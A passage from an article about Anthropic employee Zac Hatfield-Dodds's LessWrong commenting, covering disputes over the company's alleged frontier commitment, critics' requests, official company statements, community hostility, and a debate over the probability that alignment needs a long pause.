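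A LessWrong commenter later raised Moskovitz's belief with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some replied that there had never been an explicit commitment, only something the company had broadly been trying to do. The commenter considered explanations ranging from two listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei lying. The commenter thought even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, given how much money Anthropic was raising and how dangerous its product might be.

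This case doesn't fit the argument about staff comments well. Amodei had all the authority that Hatfield-Dodds lacks, but there was no written record. Hatfield-Dodds came closest to the subject in the early comment saying that "we" would practise building safe AI without advancing capabilities. They described this as an aim and did not say what Anthropic would do if it became expensive.

Critics repeatedly asked Anthropic to say what the old policy had been. Amodei touched on the subject in October 2026, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin, who had listed nine of the company's actions that troubled him. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic raises safety standards across the industry much more effectively "if the company practicing them is at the frontier", and called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. He thus explained why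 Anthropic competes at the frontier now, but not what Moskovitz and Gwern had heard.

### What came of Stein-Perlman's requests

Stein-Perlman, a critic of Anthropic, had sent Hatfield-Dodds nearly all of the 2024 list two weeks before publishing it. Its roughly twenty requests included outside audits, publication of the trust agreement, an end to non-disparagement agreements and a clear statement about the old frontier policy. Stein-Perlman also thought that Anthropic should probably encourage employees to discuss their views in public, as long as they kept its secrets and made clear that they were not speaking for the company.

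Hatfield-Dodds passed the document to some colleagues but did not answer it point by point. They said many of the requests were impossible for now. Qualified auditors were lacking, they added, and a company that wanted an audit would have to decide whom to choose, how to keep its models secure and what the auditors could publish. They replied that any change to the trust would require an update to the RSP. They would have been happy for Anthropic to share more on some subjects, but said this took time from people who were already very busy.

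Several requests were later met, at least in part. Stein-Perlman marked as done the request for a programme to reward people who find flaws in the models. The October 2024 RSP limited non-disparagement agreements. By October 2026 the evaluation group METR was commenting on the company's risk reporting, and Mowshowitz summarised METR as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk was low. The trust agreement was still private. This does not show that the list had any effect, since others were asking for the same things and Anthropic had its own reasons to act. Within three days Stein-Perlman had decided that publishing the list was "a poor use of everyone's attention".

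In the same reply, Hatfield-Dodds disclosed that they "routinely run comments past several colleagues before posting" and often redraft them afterwards. This probably makes the comments more accurate and protects confidential information. It also gives the critics a better argument than most they have used, because a comment that several Anthropic employees have checked is more than one person's opinion, yet the company takes no responsibility for it.

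### When someone speaks for the company

Anthropic can use a forum comment to make an official statement. In 2024, after Habryka drew attention to the company's non-disparagement agreements, McCandlish posted a comment on LessWrong clarifying "Anthropic's position". The account was new and unverified, but Jack Clark confirmed on Twitter that the comment was official. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and was now removing them. McCandlish added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

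McCandlish's official comments were not entirely clear, but they gave former employees a company promise they could rely on. He said he regretted that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them, and Habryka objected that the ones he knew of plainly forbade it. McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement, but Habryka still wanted direct confirmation that it had. Neel Nanda, who had signed a concealed agreement, asked whether the promise covered only safety, and later reported that Anthropic had released them from the whole agreement.

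Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, took a similar role in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. Critics said the bill would override too much state law and make it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Cimino responded on X. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) called this "the closest thing to an official response" so far. Cimino defended much of the draft but wrote, "We plan to update our discussion language on preemption", the part about state law. Mowshowitz thought he had missed the bill's central problem. Even so, Cimino announced a planned change that readers can check for, whereas Hatfield-Dodds can offer only to raise a suggestion with colleagues.

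Amodei went further in his reply to Calvin. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, including the draft bill, and defended version 3 of the RSP as necessary for flexibility. After that exchange, Pace's complaint that the leaders hardly ever engage with critics was less true than when he made it.

### Would silence help?

All three official responses followed public pressure: Habryka's scrutiny, a leak and Calvin's list. One reader told McCandlish that Anthropic should have disclosed its agreements when similar ones at OpenAI were in the news, without waiting for Habryka to build "social momentum". This pattern supports Hatfield-Dodds's decision to keep commenting. If employees stopped, Anthropic would face no more pressure to explain itself, and readers would have only the published documents and whatever the leaders said in a crisis. Friendly staff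 replies might calm some critics and so delay an official answer, but they did not prevent one in any of these cases.

Readers can also learn things from personal comments that official statements leave out. McCandlish mentioned briefly that employees could report breaches of the RSP anonymously. When someone asked how, another Anthropic employee described the process. The company had a two-page policy and an outside reporting platform that employees could still use after leaving. Reports went by default to the executive in charge of the RSP, with Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as the alternative. A reader objected that nobody would want to complain to her about Dario Amodei, her brother. The employee acknowledged the problem and promised to suggest adding another board member. Anthropic had not published details of the procedure at the time, so people outside the company were relying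 on an employee's description of an important safeguard.

Another participant from Anthropic argued that keeping information confidential by default was the only workable policy. A critic replied that the company should then work harder at deciding what it could release, and have whole teams answer questions on forums and in regular public sessions. Habryka made a less demanding suggestion, that employees explaining the RSP should say Anthropic keeps the "full right to change our policies" and promises only to announce the changes and put them through the trust.

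## How has the community received them?

In mid-2024, Hatfield-Dodds gave the fullest account of what commenting is like for them in a reply to Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic*. They called it "absolutely exhausting" and wrote that "if you say something misremembered or misinterpreted you're treated as a liar". They added that readers would take an employee's remark out of context either way, and that the employee probably couldn't correct it. They blamed "a loud minority" for making the AI safety community "the most hostile and least charitable environment I spend any time in". They kept commenting because they occasionally found useful perspectives there and thought it important to share their own.

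Confidentiality added to the strain. Hatfield-Dodds asked readers to imagine holding a long conversation about AI risk without revealing anything they had learned from LessWrong, with an independent public source for every claim and piece of jargon. Hatfield-Dodds also ran introductory AI safety courses for Anthropic employees, which kept public and confidential material apart so employees would know what they could discuss with family and friends. Around October or November 2024, Hatfield-Dodds reported that colleagues had read LessWrong threads and decided not to take part.

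That report is secondhand, and employees have other reasons to stay quiet, including confidentiality rules and a lack of time. Some colleagues, such as Karnofsky and Hubinger, have argued at length on LessWrong since then. But nobody outside the company can count the employees who read a thread and decided not to comment.

The complaints became more specific in 2026. Early in the year, Hatfield-Dodds declined to comment on a message that readers were discussing, but pointed out that Dario Amodei had not talked about superintelligence or self-improving AI. They wrote that commentary on LessWrong "often assumes a shared ontology that just doesn't exist", meaning that readers interpret what Amodei says through concepts he may not share. After version 3 of the RSP came out in February, Hatfield-Dodds was more willing to read concrete suggestions than to keep debating it in public.

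Later that year, in an argument about AI safety funding, Hatfield-Dodds asked another user to "be careful when describing what I've said", because loose paraphrases had caused them problems before and were "a strong disincentive from any public engagement", for them and for others. Hatfield-Dodds had denied that the field was "swamped with billions of undeployed dollars", and then had to explain that they were describing the present and that funding could still grow a great deal soon.

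### Do people treat Anthropic staff as liars?

A user called RobertM asked for examples of people treating Anthropic employees as liars over something misremembered or misinterpreted, and offered to take them by private message. Another user, Noosphere89, suggested the dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Noosphere89 thought people had misread the company's communications and that no such commitment existed, but wasn't sure anyone had gone as far as calling Anthropic a liar.

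A third commenter pointed to Moskovitz's and Gwern's accounts, and Noosphere89 then concluded only that Anthropic's communications were "very inconsistent". The example was a poor fit because it didn't involve a forum comment by an employee. Hatfield-Dodds did not offer an example in the thread.

Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that part of McCandlish's official comment on non-disparagement agreements seemed to him "a straightforward lie", but that dispute was about the wording of contracts rather than anyone's memory. Another participant thought company staff should be able to answer questions about the agreements without having to take questions on all of Anthropic's other policies. If readers respected that, employees would find commenting less tiring.

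The 2024 thread better supports the complaint about paraphrase. A user called TsviBT reduced the argument to a few lines of invented dialogue, in which Stein-Perlman reasoned that something must be done and that Anthropic's plan was something. Stein-Perlman called this "a very bad summary of my position". TsviBT also imagined Hatfield-Dodds coming out of the gates of a "Great Stonewall" to tell critics that the wall didn't exist, and admitted to "putting words in his mouth".

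Stein-Perlman wrote in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* that the replies tended to make them "sad and distracted", and asked people to stop, while saying that nobody was doing anything wrong. Stein-Perlman often criticises Anthropic, so the company's defenders aren't the only people who find these threads difficult.

### Sympathy and its limits

Some readers sympathised. One, who worked in policy, thought people who had never done highly confidential work "radically underestimate" how hard such work makes it to talk in public. This reader admired the AI company staff who tried, and worried that the community was giving them reasons to stop.

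Adam Scholl offered a less flattering explanation for the stress, arguing that Anthropic's plan was hard to defend because it made little sense. He said the company was trying to build a mind far smarter than any human and would rely on "periodic vibe checks" among its staff to tell whether things were going well. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, thought this summary was unfair but had some truth in it. Scholl admitted that summarizing the whole RSP in one sentence was probably rude, but he stood by it. He argued that nobody understood the models well enough to test directly for the most worrying properties, so Anthropic tested for distant signs of them and used its own judgment to decide how to respond.

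Other readers then argued about what the stress proved. One said that careful public writing is stressful whatever the merits of the case, because someone in a large audience will always misread it badly. Another replied that a responsible company would have reassuring details to offer, so it counted against the company if its employees couldn't discuss their work without making it look bad. Pace took a middle position, pointing out that being accused of stealing money is hard for anyone, but much harder for someone who did steal it.

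Pace's comparison is sensible, but it doesn't help a reader decide how much of Hatfield-Dodds's stress comes from a weak case. An innocent person can usually disclose the facts, but Hatfield-Dodds often can't, so the stress would look much the same from outside whether those facts were good or bad.

Readers have also thanked Hatfield-Dodds for particular answers, such as those about the LTBT, but have not always sympathized with Hatfield-Dodds being tired of complaints. The critic who asked in 2026 why version 3 of the RSP was not a violation agreed that people had complained without understanding how boards work and had often yelled at Hatfield-Dodds, and that Hatfield-Dodds had handled it well. But the critic thought public evidence already showed bad integrity among Anthropic's leaders. Hatfield-Dodds's earlier explanations had not addressed this, and the critic was "not net-sympathetic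 about you being tired of that part". The distinction is reasonable, though it means expecting an engineer to answer for their bosses' conduct.

### The 5 per cent estimate

The most considered assessment of Hatfield-Dodds came from Arnold in early 2025, in the discussion of Arnold's essay about Anthropic's strategy. After talking to Hatfield-Dodds and Drake Thomas, Arnold concluded that "these are people with real models", meaning worked-out views of how AI development might go. They shared many of the assumptions of Anthropic's harshest critics but didn't think the company was doing much harm. Arnold thought they would respond to better arguments, and that the usual LessWrong arguments often didn't address the points that Anthropic employees' views depended on.

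Arnold gave an example from a private conversation with Hatfield-Dodds. As Arnold understood it, Anthropic meant to stay at the frontier, build AI of roughly human ability, perhaps slow down for six to twelve months, and use that AI to help align much stronger systems. This could work if a short delay and capable AI assistants are enough to solve the remaining problems. If aligning superintelligence takes a pause of ten years or more, a lead of a few months is almost useless, and everyone loses, including whoever is ahead.

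Arnold thought that even a 15 per cent chance of needing such a pause would make it "pretty crazy" to race as Anthropic was doing. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that 15 per cent would matter, but put the chance at about 5 per cent. Arnold conceded that at 5 per cent he would not know how to weigh this danger against the danger of people misusing AI to cause a catastrophe. He was pleased to have found a "double crux", a question whose answer could change both people's minds. He also suspected that Anthropic employees had biased reasons for their low estimates.

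A footnote to the figure, apparently in Hatfield-Dodds's own words, gave "2%-5% on this exact claim" but a possibly much higher chance that the problem would take years of sequential research with models stronger than those of the time. Their estimate of the chance of disaster was separate, and in their 2023 essay they had put it much higher than 5 per cent. The two views are compatible if, for example, someone expects workable safety methods to exist but thinks reckless developers may not use them.

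Ryan Greenblatt disagreed that the number was so important. He also put the chance at about 5 per cent, but said that raising it to 15 or even 50 wouldn't change his strategy. He guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-timed one-year pause might cut the overall risk from around 40 per cent to 20, and said it was much easier to get than a twenty-year pause. Arnold replied that Greenblatt had more or less convinced him that his own reasoning, as stated, was not very persuasive. The 5 per cent figure explains why Arnold and Hatfield-Dodds disagreed, but other people could share Hatfield-Dodds's estimate and still want Anthropic to behave differently.

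### How should people criticise Anthropic?

Forum members also disagree about what fair criticism looks like. On 28 November 2025, Mikhail Samin published a long essay on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic would be untrustworthy unless its governance changed. Samin listed apparent broken promises, lobbying against regulation and weaknesses in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and urged employees to consider what evidence would make them leave.

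Richard Ngo, one of the former OpenAI employees Habryka had named, agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that someone should collect the evidence. But he thought the essay was mainly an attempt to lower trust in the company, not to work out what was going on there. Samin had written, for instance, that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Ngo asked whether this was based on figures for staff, computing power or executives' time, or only on the fact that both companies sell things. He wanted fewer, better-supported claims and a clear standard that Anthropic had broken. He feared that criticism without these would create "a miasma of distrust" between Anthropic and LessWrong.

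Samin replied that a blunt conclusion is sometimes the right one, and promised to edit any part Ngo could show was unfair. Ngo had also criticised Samin's earlier posts and wondered whether a Russian upbringing explained Samin's suspicion of powerful institutions. Samin objected to both, and another reader disliked how much the discussion had turned to psychoanalysing people. Someone else said that motives were irrelevant because Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them. On the EA Forum, one commenter praised the same essay as "very thorough".

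Ngo acknowledged that his standard makes criticism harder, because critics must justify every line to him. He also disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. His demand for precision is fair for a charge as serious as untrustworthiness. But outsiders often can't get the figures he wanted, and if critics had to wait for them, Anthropic could avoid a lot of criticism by publishing less.

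There is no sign that Hatfield-Dodds joined this argument, but they criticise others in much the way Ngo asked for. When LessWrong users spread alarming headlines about a Covid experiment that killed 80 per cent of the infected mice, Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that the original strain had killed every mouse infected with it, and asked people to check such details before posting. They can also be blunt. In 2026 they told one user that "you are enormously overestimating your probability of success", and asked whether the user had a forecasting record that would justify such confidence.

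### What do the votes show?

In the 2024 thread, readers favored the critics. Pace's attack on the leadership's secrecy had 44 karma and an agreement score of 23. A comment by the user aysja, which said that Anthropic owed humanity a clearer account of its decisions, had 35 karma and an agreement score of 23. TsviBT's most popular comment, with 33 karma and an agreement score of 39, imagined Anthropic admitting that it had no credible plan, and ended by guessing that "Zac feels he has to pretend" to have one. Hatfield-Dodds's comment endorsing the confidentiality policies, and saying that the people who set them saw the difficulty of public communication as a downside, had 2 karma.

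These scores are weak evidence of how readers regard Hatfield-Dodds. People who agreed with TsviBT may have endorsed the complaint about Anthropic but not the remark about its employee. Hatfield-Dodds's defence was short and came deep in a long thread, so it may have only 2 points because hardly anyone voted.

Even a large number of votes can be hard to interpret. Arnold watched the karma of his essay on Anthropic rise and then fall within a day, and couldn't tell why. He wondered whether the downvotes came from people who found the essay too soft on Anthropic, people who thought its arguments against the company were poor, or people who wanted a better case that alignment is hard.

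### Has their activity changed?

Hatfield-Dodds seems to share company material less often than before. The five posts listed first on their profile in April 2024 all date from 2023, and four of them relayed something from Anthropic. The best-documented later posts of this kind are from October 2024 and January 2026. It is harder to say whether they also comment less, without a count of comments by year.

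The range of subjects Hatfield-Dodds writes about has hardly changed. Their most popular early comments covered Covid, the evolution of grasses, a chess-playing AI and Anthropic. In early 2026 they wrote about nuclear arms control and posted a long review of biological methods for raising human intelligence, with advice for prospective parents.

Even on the subject of Anthropic, Hatfield-Dodds seems to have lost patience more with arguments about policy than with suggestions. Some time after the exchange about version 3, a discussion turned to a test of how AI models reason about decisions. The test left out a theory popular on LessWrong, and Hatfield-Dodds offered $256 of their own money, or $512 to a reasonable charity, to anyone who would add it and publish the result. They also said they could put the expanded test in front of the relevant team.
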